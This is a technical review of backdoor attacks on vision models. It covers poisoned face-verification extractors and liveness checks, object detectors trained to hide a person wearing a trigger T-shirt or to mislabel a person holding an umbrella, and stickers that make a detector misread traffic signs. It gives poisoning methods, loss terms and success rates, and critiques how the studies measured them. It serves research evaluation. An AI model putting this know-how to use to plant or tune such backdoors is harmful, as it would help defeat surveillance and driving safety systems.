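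*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes an earlier attack of this kind that did better because it targeted a different type of model, a network that takes two pictures and directly outputs whether they match. Such a network can learn to output a match whenever the attacker's face appears, so that face serves as the trigger. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoning 1% of the data gave an ASR above 90% with 94% accuracy on ordinary pairs, but the attacker had to design and train the network.

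The all-to-one attack needs only poisoned data. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images with digital triggers, which were a small random patch, a wave pattern over the whole face and a mask pattern. They measured the ASR as the share of pairs of different people, both with the trigger, that the extractor accepted as the same person. It was close to 100% on five extractors, which still performed about as well on ordinary faces. On one of them, the patch still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.05% but failed at 0.01%. This extractor trained on batches of 1,024 images, so about every second batch contained a poisoned image at the higher rate, and about every tenth at the lower rate. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the backdoor fades if the batches with poisoned images are too far apart.

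### Backdoors in a complete system

A backdoored extractor is only one part of a system. Before it receives a face, the picture usually goes through three other steps:

1. A detector finds the face and marks landmarks such as the eyes.
2. Alignment software uses the landmarks to rotate and crop the face, so that the eyes are always in the same place.
3. A liveness check rejects faces that seem to be printed photographs or videos on a screen.

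Le Roux and colleagues built 20 systems from two detectors, two liveness checks and five extractors, and put a backdoor in one model at a time. They define a survival rate for the attack as a product:

$$\text{survival rate} = \text{AP}_{\text{detector}}\times \text{FAR}_{\text{liveness}}\times \text{FAR}_{\text{extractor}}.$$

The three factors are the detector's average precision on triggered faces and two false acceptance rates: the share of detected faces that the liveness check lets through, and the share of the remaining pairs that the extractor wrongly matches. For a patch backdoor in the MobileFaceNet extractor, the product is 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. The extractor wrongly matches nearly all the pairs that reach it, but the untampered liveness check stops about four in five of the patched faces.

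The table gives survival rates for systems with this extractor and the same type of detector. AENet and MobileNetV2 are the two liveness checks.

| Backdoored model | Trigger | With AENet | With MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | Random patch | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Extractor | Wave pattern over the face | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Liveness check | Pasted glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Detector, shifts landmarks | Wave pattern over the face | 93.4% | 0.9% |
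| Detector, reports a false face | Square with wave pattern | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| None | Optimized mask | 23.6% | 26.0% |

The two detector attacks come from *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (2025). In one, the detector reports rotated landmarks, so the alignment step turns the face to an unusual angle. The later models have not learned to handle such pictures, and the untampered extractor gives these pictures similar embeddings. In the other, the detector reports a printed pattern as a face. If the insider and the attacker present the same pattern, the extractor compares the pattern with itself.

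Le Roux and colleagues conclude that one backdoored model is enough to compromise a whole system. Their results support this for some systems, but the best attack's success rate falls from 93.4% to 0.9% with a different liveness check. An attacker who supplies only the detector may not know which check the customer will use.

The survival rate also counts the liveness check only once, although both the insider and the attacker must pass it, so it applies only if the insider has already enrolled. If the insider had the same chance of passing as the attacker, the 19.8% for the patch would fall to about 4%, unless the insider could keep trying. Staff supervising enrolment might also ask the insider to remove the trigger.

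*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) presents a backdoor in the liveness check itself and notes that such backdoors have received little attention. When tested alone, the liveness checks that Le Roux and colleagues backdoored accepted up to 100% of fake faces with the trigger. The pasted glasses succeeded in the complete system partly because the untampered extractor matched 62.5% of pairs of different people in the same glasses. With another extractor, the survival rate was only 20%. These figures don't cover what may be the simplest use of such a backdoor, which is to hold up a photograph of an enrolled person with the trigger added. The extractor would then only have to recognise that person correctly.

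The mask in the last row of the table requires no backdoor. It comes from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024), which argues that poisoning the training data is far from feasible because attackers often don't know which system they face. The paper instead optimizes a mask pattern that gives different wearers similar embeddings on an ordinary extractor. An insider still has to enrol with the mask on, but the survival rate is slightly higher than for the patch backdoor. An attacker who already has an insider therefore gains little from a patch backdoor in the extractor, except that the trigger can be smaller and less conspicuous.

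Le Roux and colleagues also tested some triggers in front of a webcam. A printed pattern that made the detector report a false face had a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the attacker used the same pattern. The pattern that shifts landmarks was unreliable, and the detector's output flickered between the correct and the shifted positions.

Their most realistic trigger was a beige sticky note held in the hand. They photographed the note from 20 angles, pasted the pictures into training images with random variations, and trained an extractor that reached an ASR of 100% on digital tests. Ten people then posed with a real note in nine sessions over two days. The survival rate was about 70% for pairs of photographs from the same day, but only about 20% for pairs from different days. They attribute the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The note also failed when the hand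 covered two of its edges or squeezed it so that light fell on it unevenly. An insider would normally enrol some time before the attacker arrives, so 20% is closer to what a real attacker could expect.

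## Clothing and everyday objects as triggers in object detectors

An object detector searches a whole scene for people, cars and other things, while a door camera looks at one face from close by. A detector's trigger can therefore be much larger than a pair of glasses, and the attacker can do more than make the system misidentify someone. For example, a T-shirt can act as a trigger that makes the detector miss the person wearing it.

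### How changed annotations create each effect

Each training image for a detector comes with a list of annotations, each giving a class and the corners of a box, for example "person, 120, 80, 220, 380". During training, the detector proposes boxes all over the image. Where a proposed box matches an annotated one, the loss is lower when the box fits closely and the class is right. Everywhere else, the loss is lower when the detector reports nothing. An object without an annotation therefore counts as background, and an attacker can change what the detector learns by editing the list.

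*BadDet*, by Chan and colleagues, introduced three edits to a detector's training annotations. Deleting a box trains the detector to treat people with the trigger as background, changing the class trains it to misclassify them, and adding a box trains it to detect the trigger itself as an object. Most later work on backdoors in detectors starts from these edits.

They tested the edits with a half-transparent chessboard pattern that software inserted into the images. The target class was "person", the class that vanishes in the disappearance attack. The ASR in the table is the share of triggers that produced a false person, or the share of objects that changed class or vanished. They counted only boxes with both confidence and IoU above 0.5.

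| Attack | Images poisoned | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10% | 98% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Misclassification | 30% | 88% | 63% | 76% | 59% |
| Disappearance | 20% | 67% | 80% | 55% | 57% |

VOC and COCO are standard collections of everyday photographs, with 20 and 80 object classes. Generation is the easiest attack because the detector only has to learn what the trigger looks like. In the other two, the trigger has to outweigh the appearance of a real object. Disappearance also needs many examples. People are the most common class in the data, so an attacker who wants to hide a person has many images to poison. When Chan and colleagues targeted sheep instead, they could poison only 1% of the images, and the attack success rate fell to 37%.

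### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

*BadDet* used only digital triggers. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first physical disappearance attack on a detector, and Ma and colleagues published a fuller version in 2025. Their trigger was the blue bear T-shirt described earlier. They added photographs in which the shirt's wearers had no bounding boxes to about 14,000 images from VOC, so that about 3% of the training data was poisoned.

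None of the people who wore the blue shirt in the 19 test videos appeared in the training photographs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each scene, which is the share of frames in which the detector draws no box that matches the wearer at an IoU of 0.5. For Faster R-CNN, the table compares an attacker who only supplies data with one who also controls the training.

| Scene | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN, data only | Faster R-CNN, training control |
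|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rooms | 1–2 m | 91% | 95% | 100% | 4% | 89% |
| Corridor with backlight | up to 5 m | 98% | 100% | 91% | 2% | 99% |
| Camera circling the wearer | up to 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 97% |
| Open space outdoors | up to 7 m | 99% | 99% | 98% | 5% | 95% |
| Car park entrance | up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Basketball court, over 10 people | 1–10 m | 100% | 99% | 100% | 3% | 89% |
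| Crowded canteen | under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | not reported | 100% |

The three one-stage detectors missed the wearer almost everywhere but still detected the other people, chairs, plants and bicycles in the scene. The usual accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor. YOLOv3's average precision for people was 89.2 without the backdoor and 88.7 with it, and YOLOv4's overall score rose slightly, which Ma and colleagues attributed to the extra training.

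YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 did worst in the small rooms, even though the camera was close. Ma and colleagues attribute this to poor light. They name lighting and distance as the most important factors because both affect how clearly the camera captures the bear.

The attack fails when the camera cannot see the bear. In one video, three people walked down the car park ramp with their backs to the camera, and the detector missed the person in the blue shirt in only 5 of 661 frames. Ma and colleagues leave this video out of their averages. They write that the detectors found the wearer whenever the bear was out of sight, including in the video with the circling camera, yet they report an ASR of 100% for that video on two detectors. The percentages therefore seem to cover only frames in which the print is visible. A surveillance camera that films someone arriving and leaving would probably detect them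 on the way out, unless they wore the shirt back to front, which Ma and colleagues found also works.

A trigger that anyone can buy should not respond to every similar shirt. Five students took turns wearing the blue shirt while the others wore the same bear design in other colours. The backdoor hid only the person in blue, even though two of the other colours had not appeared in training. Ma and colleagues also bought three blue shirts with different pictures, and the detector missed their wearers in 0.4%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. The training photographs had included the bear on other colours but no other pictures on blue, so the detector had learned to distinguish the trigger by colour better than by picture. Ma and colleagues expect that adding such shirts to the training data, with bounding boxes, would remove most of these false activations.

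The 50 photographs that Ma and colleagues added to cover poor light and long range raised the average ASR on YOLOv3 from 86% to 98%. In one of the basketball court videos, it rose from 58% to 100%. As *CIS-BA* points out, the added samples came from the kinds of scene in which the attack had done poorly. An attacker who only supplies data usually can't film the victim's detector failing, so the 86% may be closer to what such an attacker would get.

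*Dangerous Cloak* compares its results with those of printed adversarial patches and shirts, which hid people in 17 to 64% of cases. But those studies used an older detector, YOLOv2, and different recordings.

### Why deleting a box did not work on Faster R-CNN

When the attacker could only supply data, the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN averaged 14%. Most of that average came from two of the car park videos, which reached 89% and 81%, while the other 14 videos averaged 4%. Ma and colleagues do not explain the two exceptions.

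They trace the general failure to how a two-stage detector learns. Its first stage, the region proposal network, starts from a fixed grid of candidate boxes called anchors and learns to sort them into objects and background. An anchor that overlaps an annotated box by more than 0.7 counts as an object, and one that overlaps every annotated box by less than 0.3 counts as background. The training software uses only about 256 anchors per image and picks the background ones at random.

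A person without a box counts as background, so the detector learns from them only if the random sample of anchors includes one that covers them. With input images 600 pixels wide, as in this experiment, a typical design has about 12,000 anchors, and each has a roughly 2% chance of being picked in a given step. One-stage detectors such as YOLO generally train on all positions in the image, so the missing box affects training every time the image is used.

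This account also explains why changing a label works better on Faster R-CNN than deleting it. A mislabelled person still has a box, so the anchors on that person count as objects and are nearly always used in training. When Dunnett and colleagues tried both edits on the same traffic sign data, changing the class gave an ASR of 96% on Faster R-CNN and deleting the box gave 4%. After a class change, though, the correct label often appeared alongside the wrong one. Deletion gave 59 to 94% on three other detectors. The image-scaling attack described earlier, in which 20 images made Faster R-CNN misclassify the wearer about 93% of the time, fits this pattern.

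Two-stage detectors do not always resist disappearance attacks better, though. In *BadDet*, deletion worked better on Faster R-CNN (67 and 80%) than on YOLOv3 (55 and 57%). Chan and colleagues poisoned 20% of the images and removed the label of every person in each, so there were many more unlabelled people for the random draw to include. On COCO, Dunnett and colleagues measured similar rates for Faster R-CNN (40%) and the one-stage FCOS (35%). The amount of poison and the kind of image seem to matter about as much as the number of stages.

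An attacker who controls the training can avoid the random draw. Ma and colleagues made two changes. They annotated the person in the blue shirt correctly, so that the software would select the anchors around them, and then switched those anchors from "object" to "background". They also added a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_f=\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{x\in D_p}\mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(F(x),\,F(x_{\text{mask}})\big)$$

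Here $D_p$ is the set of poisoned images, $F$ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, and $x_{\text{mask}}$ is the image $x$ with a grey block over the wearer. SmoothL1 measures how far apart the two sets of features are. This term is small only if the network produces the same features for a person in the shirt as for a grey block, which leaves the later stages with nothing to detect.

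With both changes, the same poisoned photographs produced an average ASR of 94%, and mean average precision stayed at 79.8. Dunnett and colleagues reached 95% on traffic signs with a different change to the loss. Faster R-CNN is therefore no harder to backdoor than YOLO for an attacker who trains models for others, but it is much harder for one who only sells photographs.

### What survives when the victim retrains the model

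Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when a victim downloads a backdoored detector and adapts it. They taught their CenterNet model two new classes, elephants and stop signs. The new training set combined VOC with COCO photographs, 300 for each of the 20 old classes and 158 for the two new ones. They mention no poisoned photographs in this set. They first retrained only part of the network and then all of it.

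The ASR fell from 99% to an average of 78.5%. Retraining changes the weights that carry the backdoor, but the model can't learn from the new pictures that the blue shirt is harmless unless some of them show it with a box around its wearer. The ASR stayed at 100% in the four videos shot within 2 m of the wearer, but dropped to between 53 and 81% outdoors and between 64 and 71% on the basketball court. The model still seems to respond to a large, clear bear, but less reliably to a small one.

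Chan and colleagues had found that backdoors with digital triggers also survived when they retrained COCO detectors on clean VOC images. Generation attacks still worked in over 90% of cases and disappearance attacks in 51 to 63%, but misclassification attacks fell to about 18%. They suggest that misclassification fell because the two datasets define some classes differently. For example, "tv" in VOC includes computer monitors, so the model has to relearn what a television looks like, and the trigger no longer outweighs the new features.

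### Flooding and blinding a detector

The T-shirt affects only the person wearing it, while the two backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' *Detector Collapse* disable the detector for the whole scene. Both change the training loss and leave the annotations unchanged. The model trains as usual on clean images, but on images with the trigger it trains on a second loss that is lower when detection fails. The training procedure keeps adjusting the balance between the two losses so that neither task dominates.

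The flooding attack, called SPONGE, makes the detector report objects where there are none. The second loss trains the detector to classify as much of the background as possible as objects, with high confidence. It also favours small boxes, which overlap less, so more of them survive non-maximum suppression. Suppression then has to compare many more pairs of boxes, which slows the detector. In the worst case, $n$ boxes require $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 45 for ten boxes and about 50 million for ten thousand.

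The blinding attack, by contrast, pushes the detector to classify every region as background and to spread its confidence evenly over the classes, so that any remaining boxes score below the detection threshold.

Zhang and colleagues measured both on COCO images with a digital trigger. The precision figures in the table are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The times are for an RTX 4090, a fast graphics card.

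| Detector | mAP with trigger, no backdoor | mAP with trigger, flooding | mAP with trigger, blinding | Time per image, no backdoor | Time per image, flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 32.6 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 5 ms | 114 ms |
| Faster R-CNN | 33.2 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 77 ms | 754 ms |

Without the trigger, the backdoored detectors scored at most 1.6 points lower than clean ones. YOLOv5 normally keeps up easily with a camera that takes 30 frames per second, or one every 33 ms. At 114 ms per frame, it can process fewer than one frame in three, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 1.6 m in that time. Nearly all the late boxes are also wrong, so the delay matters less.

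An operator would recognize a screen full of false boxes as a malfunction, and a driving system could respond by stopping, but a blinded detector's output would look like that of an ordinary empty street. In the physical tests described earlier, a real basketball within 5 m of the camera triggered the attack in about three quarters of the frames.

### A person under an umbrella

A shirt, a ball or the mug in *DETOUR* works as a trigger because of how it looks. *CIS-BA* instead uses the relative position of two ordinary objects, such as a person holding an umbrella overhead. An earlier attack, which Ma and colleagues cite, had already made a detector label such a person as a traffic light. *CIS-BA* adds a precise definition of the pose and a way to plant the backdoor by changing only the annotations.

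The method works as follows:

1. **Choose a partner for the victim class.** For people, the attacker looks for a class that often appears close to them. The score for each candidate is the share of pairs whose boxes overlap plus their average IoU.
2. **Define the pose as a relation between boxes.** Image coordinates start at the top left, so $y$ grows downwards. With $p$ for the person and $u$ for the umbrella, the pose counts as a trigger if
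$$x_u^{\min}<x_p^{\min},\qquad x_p^{\max}<x_u^{\max},\qquad y_u^{\min}<y_p^{\min}<y_u^{\max}.$$
The umbrella has to extend beyond the person on both sides, and the top of the person's box has to lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's.
3. **Search the annotations.** A short program can find all pairs that meet these conditions, since the annotations already contain the classes and coordinates. In COCO it found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images, a poisoning rate of 1.5%.
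4. **Edit the labels.** The attacker changes "person" to "stop sign" in these pairs, or deletes the person's entry.

The attacker takes no photographs and alters no pixels, so a firm that only draws bounding boxes for a customer could carry out the attack. The attack became reliable only at a poisoning rate above 0.9%, so an attacker who finds too few suitable pairs in the dataset has to choose another pose.

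The researchers tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine videos totalling 17,100 frames. In six, the person held the umbrella steadily overhead while the light, angle or distance changed. The ASR, the share of frames in which the detector misclassified or missed the person, was between 96 and 100% in every video, including one in which the person turned all the way round and one that covered distances from 1 to 17 m. The T-shirt failed when seen from behind and was tested only up to 10 m. However, an umbrella looks much the same from all sides and is far larger than a printed bear, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the relation between the objects and how much from size.

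The other three videos, in which the person moved the umbrella in and out of the trigger pose, give better evidence that the relation matters. The ASR averaged 95 to 98% while the pose met the conditions, but the backdoor fired in only 0.5 to 3.9% of frames on average when it did not, even though the same person and umbrella were in view. YOLOv3 makes predictions on grids of different fineness, and the backdoor appeared on a grid of 40 by 40 cells but not on one of 80 by 80. This is probably because the image area the network uses for each smaller cell is too small to include both the person and the umbrella.

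Most of the errors occurred when the pose was close to the limits. Error rates were highest when YOLOv8 was tested with a different umbrella. It misclassified the person in 11% of the frames that should have been safe and failed to do so in 8% of those that should have triggered the attack. The tests used two people and two umbrellas, so they provide little evidence of how well the attack works across the variety of umbrellas people carry.

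Because the trigger consists of two objects, the attacker can also change how the detector reports both at once. Such attacks made YOLOv3 report the person as a stop sign and the umbrella as a boat in 99.99% of frames, or miss both in 95%.

The attack's weakness is that anyone can trigger it. The false trigger rates cover only people who hold an umbrella in some other position. A stranger who holds one overhead, as most pedestrians do in the rain, sets off the backdoor as designed. Overall precision still fell by less than one point because such scenes are rare in the test data. If they are as common there as in the training images, about 75 of the 5,000 test images contain one. However, an owner who looked through the detector's mistakes would find people under umbrellas labelled as stop signs.

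### Overlap as the trigger

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) places the mechanism that activates the backdoor partly outside the neural network, in non-maximum suppression. The trigger is an overlap between two objects in the image, whatever they look like. In one example, when a person stands partly in front of a sheep, the detector labels the sheep as a dog.

To plant the backdoor, they add a second box to each sheep in the poisoned images. It lies slightly to the right of the real one and has the label "dog". They also add a ranking loss, which requires control of the training and enforces this order of confidence:

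$$\text{trigger (person)} > \text{victim (sheep)} > \text{target (dog)}$$

A made-up example shows how the order can determine whether a false detection survives. Suppose all boxes are 100 pixels wide and equally tall. The sheep's box has a confidence of 0.9, and a false dog box 30 pixels to its right has 0.7. Their IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5, so suppression keeps the sheep and deletes the dog. Then a person appears with a confidence of 0.95 and a box 30 pixels to the left of the sheep's. The person's box also has an IoU of 0.54 with the sheep's, so suppression deletes the sheep. Its IoU with the dog's box is only 40/160, or 0.25, so the dog survives. The network proposes the same sheep and dog boxes in both cases, but suppression keeps the dog instead of the sheep when the person is present.

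The effect depends on which extra boxes are added. A shifted box labeled "sheep" makes the detector report the animal in the wrong place, which the three edits in *BadDet* do not cover. Two extra boxes make a new object appear. To make an object disappear, Huo and colleagues add no box and rely only on the ranking.

If suppression is set to compare only boxes of the same class, as it usually is, a person's box can never delete a sheep's, and the false dog is always visible. The attack as described therefore needs a detector that compares boxes across classes, unless the network also learns to lower the victim's confidence when the objects overlap. The supplement to *Phantom* hints at such learning when it attributes disappearance to learned "confidence suppression".

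On four versions of YOLO from v8 to v12, the attack success rate across the four effects was 79 to 89% on COCO and 91 to 98% on VOC. Mean average precision on clean images fell by at most 0.7 points. The COCO success rates are all multiples of 1/65, so each probably comes from only 65 test cases.

The researchers demonstrated the attack outdoors with real cars and pedestrians. When a person overlapped a car in the image, the detector labelled the person as a pizza, assigned them a random class, or missed them. The supplement describes the missed detections as stable across viewpoints and distances but gives no success rates for these scenes, so the physical evidence is much more limited than for the T-shirt or the umbrella.

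An attacker who uses overlap as a trigger needs no special object, so inspectors have nothing to find. But Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is very sensitive to the size and position of the triggering object. For example, if a person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall stands directly in front of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall, their boxes have an IoU of only about 0.27. To reach a threshold of 0.5, the two objects must look similar in size and line up closely from the camera's position, which an attacker on the street can't easily arrange. A lower threshold would make this easier, but passers-by would then often set off the backdoor by accident.

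The attack also fails on detectors that do not use non-maximum suppression, such as DETR, so the weakness that *Phantom* exploits may become less common as users replace older detectors.

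## Stickers on traffic signs

The standard example of a physical backdoor is a sticker that makes a car misclassify a stop sign. This attack is harder than the T-shirt attack because the sticker covers only a small part of the sign and the camera approaches it at speed from tens of metres away.

### The first backdoored sign detector

Gu and colleagues introduced the traffic-sign example in 2017. They trained Faster R-CNN on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They digitally pasted the triggers into copies of the training images, using the annotated bounding boxes to position and scale them. The boxes do not indicate which way a sign faces, so the pasted triggers did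 not tilt with the signs.

In the main attack, they labelled stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Triggered stop signs classified as speed-limit signs | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | not applicable | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

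Gu and colleagues point out that average accuracy stayed close to normal, so the detector would pass a customer's check. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. A customer who checked each class separately might well have rejected the detector backdoored with the bomb sticker.

In another version of the attack, each triggered sign had a random wrong label. The detector then classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square correctly. A detector without a backdoor classified 82.0% of the same images correctly, down from its usual 90%. The drop was largest for speed-limit signs, perhaps because the square covered part of the number.

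All of these tests used digitally pasted triggers. For a physical test, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The 95% is the network's own score for that picture and does not mean that the note would work 95% of the time. The test shows that a real note can set off a backdoor trained on pasted squares, but one photograph of one sign cannot show how often it does so, or from how far away.

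Gu and colleagues took the note down afterwards for safety. An attacker would have to leave it up until the intended car came past, and anyone could peel it off in the meantime. *FIGhost* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by using fluorescent ink.

The researchers also looked for the backdoor inside the network. In their digit reader, some filters in the first layer had specialised in detecting the trigger. In the sign detector, they found no such filters, but they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. They think this is because the trigger appears on signs at many sizes and angles, so the network needs several layers to detect it.

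An attacker who controls the training can strengthen these neurons. Gu and colleagues multiplied their input weights by 20 before adapting the network to Swedish signs. This lowered accuracy on triggered Swedish signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%.

### Filming stickers from cars and drones

Doan and colleagues tested physical triggers on a much larger scale. Their DriveByFlyBy collection has 44 videos with over 32,000 frames. For the traffic signs, they fixed a phone to a car's dashboard and filmed from 10 to 60 m away while driving past at 30 to 80 km/h. They also tested vehicle detection by flying a drone with a camera 20 m above moving cars that had stickers on top.

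The sign triggers were a blue sticky note and a flower sticker. The blue note appears at the top of the sign, at the bottom or just outside it, and some videos show more than one note. The videos were filmed in direct sun and in the shade of trees, and some have no trigger.

The test is demanding because a distant sticker covers few pixels. At the resolution used, a phone camera might have a focal length of about 2,800 pixels. By the pinhole formula, a sticky note 7.6 cm wide would then span 21 pixels at 10 m and 3.5 pixels at 60 m. If the detector's software shrinks each frame to a third of its width, the note would span 7 pixels at 10 m and about 1 pixel at 60 m.

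Doan and colleagues tested several detectors on the videos. They concluded that ordinary poisoning with pasted triggers does not produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it works on classifiers.

Dunnett and colleagues developed an alternative called MORPHING, which divides a training image into a grid and adds objects with the trigger to empty squares. The objects come from a separate collection that includes photographs of real triggers. Unlike ordinary poisoning, this method trains the detector on triggers that a camera has captured, with real lighting and blur, and can put several of them in one image. The poisoning rate is the probability that an empty square receives an object.

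Dunnett and colleagues object that an attacker must assemble the extra collection and that the method suits only scenes with enough empty space. A reviewer might also wonder why a road scene has signs in odd places.

Doan and colleagues describe MORPHING as "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. They report that it also works when the poisoned images are correctly annotated or contain invisible triggers. In their demonstration videos, a detector labels stickered stop, give-way, keep-left and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In other clips, it does not detect the stickered signs at all. The clips show that the attack can work from a moving car and on many kinds of sign, but as demonstrations they do not show how often it fails.

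### Two labels on one sign

In *BadDet+*, Dunnett and colleagues argue that earlier studies measured attack success badly. They then compare several attacks using the stickered signs from these videos.

One criticism of reporting only the attack success rate (ASR) is that it counts an attack as successful even when the detector labels the same sign both "stop" and "110 km/h". Complete misclassification requires both a high ASR and a low true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects still reported under their correct class.

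The two numbers together set a minimum for how often both labels appear:

$$\text{share with both labels}\ \ge\ \text{ASR}+\text{TDR}-100\%.$$

For example, if the detector reports the wrong label on 90% of signs and the right label on 70%, it must report both labels on at least 60% of signs.

It is less clear how a double label would affect a car. The car's planning software might use the more confident label or the more cautious one. ASR and TDR do not show which label has the higher confidence.

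The second criticism concerns how some studies measure disappearance attacks. They put the trigger on every object in the test images and report how far mean average precision (mAP) falls. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) does this for an attack meant to hide any object with the trigger. But mAP also falls when a detector draws too many boxes. Suppose it finds all ten signs in a set of images but also draws a false box near each one with higher confidence. At most half of the boxes are right at any confidence threshold, so the average precision can't exceed 50%, even though no sign has disappeared.

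Dunnett and colleagues found that detectors trained with this attack, which shrinks the annotated boxes of triggered objects to zero width and height, often produced duplicate boxes or "phantom" boxes beside the object. On COCO photographs, FCOS stopped reporting only 29% of triggered objects under their true class, and Faster R-CNN only 44%, even though their mAP with triggers was 4.9 and 3.8, which would suggest almost total disappearance. The attack did work on DINO, a transformer-based detector, which stopped reporting 98% of triggered objects under their true class and had an mAP of 0.2.

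The two results are not fully comparable, because the mAP test puts triggers on all objects at once, while Dunnett and colleagues measured disappearance with a trigger on one object at a time. Several triggers in one image might interfere with each other. Even so, an mAP close to zero is poor evidence that objects have vanished.

Dunnett and colleagues also criticise tests with a fixed trigger size. An attack called Align leaves all annotations correct and pastes triggers into the background, so the detector learns to treat whatever lies under the trigger as background. When they scaled the trigger to each object instead of using the training size, the attack success rate fell from 62% to 38% on Faster R-CNN. Training with triggers of random sizes removed the difference.

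### Penalising the correct label

BadDet+ is also the name of the attack that Dunnett and colleagues propose. It treats disappearance as a kind of misclassification in which the target class is "background". In both cases the detector has to stop giving the object its true class, so the attack adds a penalty for doing that:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{atk}}=\sum_{\substack{i,j:\ m_i=1\\ \mathrm{IoU}(\hat b_j,\,b_i)>\rho}}-\log\big[1-\sigma(z_{j,y_i}-\tau)\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{P}_{\text{atk}}.$$

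Here $b_i$ is the annotated box of object $i$, $y_i$ is its true class, and $m_i=1$ if the object has the trigger. $\hat b_j$ is a predicted box, and $z_{j,y_i}$ is the detector's raw score for the true class in that box. The sum includes every predicted box that overlaps a triggered object by more than $\rho$. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the score above which the penalty becomes substantial. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's ordinary loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

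The penalty for a box is about 5 when its score is 5 above $\tau$, 0.69 at $\tau$, and 0.007 at 5 below $\tau$. Training therefore lowers the "stop" score of every box around a triggered stop sign until it is well below $\tau$, where the penalty has little further effect. The ordinary loss, computed with the attacker's edited annotations, raises the score for the target class or for background. The penalty sum excludes objects without a trigger.

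Dunnett and colleagues call this a log-barrier penalty, but it grows roughly in proportion to how far the score exceeds $\tau$, rather than becoming infinite at the limit as a strict barrier would.

The formula suits detectors that score each class independently. Faster R-CNN makes the classes compete for a total probability of 1, so there the attack replaces the raw score with the log-odds of the true class against all the others:

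$$s_{j,y_i}=z_{j,y_i}-\log\sum_{c\ne y_i}e^{z_{j,c}}.$$

Only an attacker who controls training can add such a term. The main experiments also use a poisoning rate of 50%, with one triggered object in each poisoned image. Lower rates had some effect, and the ASR rose steadily as the rate went from 1% to 30%. The extra computation adds at most 12 minutes to each pass through the COCO training data.

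The damage to clean performance depends on the detector. When Dunnett and colleagues trained the disappearance attack on traffic signs, Faster R-CNN's clean mAP fell only from 55.3 to 54.0, but DINO's fell from 59.3 to 53.2. A customer who had trained DINO before might notice the six-point drop.

### From pasted squares to real stickers

Dunnett and colleagues trained their detectors on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs, with a small pasted blue square as the trigger. They tested each detector on unseen photographs with pasted squares and on Doan and colleagues' footage of real signs with blue notes.

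The table gives the disappearance ASR, averaged over three sticker placements (the top of the sign, the bottom, and both). "Deleted boxes" means ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker only removes the annotations of triggered signs.

| Detector | BadDet+, pasted | BadDet+, real | Deleted boxes, pasted | Deleted boxes, real | MORPHING, pasted | MORPHING, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8% | 59.6% | 59.0% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 15.2% |
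| Faster R-CNN | 94.9% | 62.0% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| DINO | 97.8% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 70.3% | 64.3% | 54.9% |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0% | 65.6% | 65.1% | 35.5% | 54.4% | 50.7% |

BadDet+ was the most effective attack on all four detectors, but it lost 13 to 34 points on real stickers. Few of the missed signs are likely to be ordinary detection failures, because Faster R-CNN with deleted boxes, a detector whose backdoor did not work, missed only 0.5% of the stickered signs.

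The two test sets also differ in their signs, camera and distances, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the change from pasted to real triggers. The videos include signs without stickers, and pasting blue squares onto those would have shown how much of the drop came from the sticker itself.

The choice of colour may have made the attack less effective. Dunnett and colleagues used blue because the notes in the videos are blue. They had expected red and yellow to blend into the signs, but in tests with pasted squares, other colours usually did better than blue. On FCOS, the disappearance ASR was 84% with a blue square, 93% with a red one and 96% with a green or yellow one.

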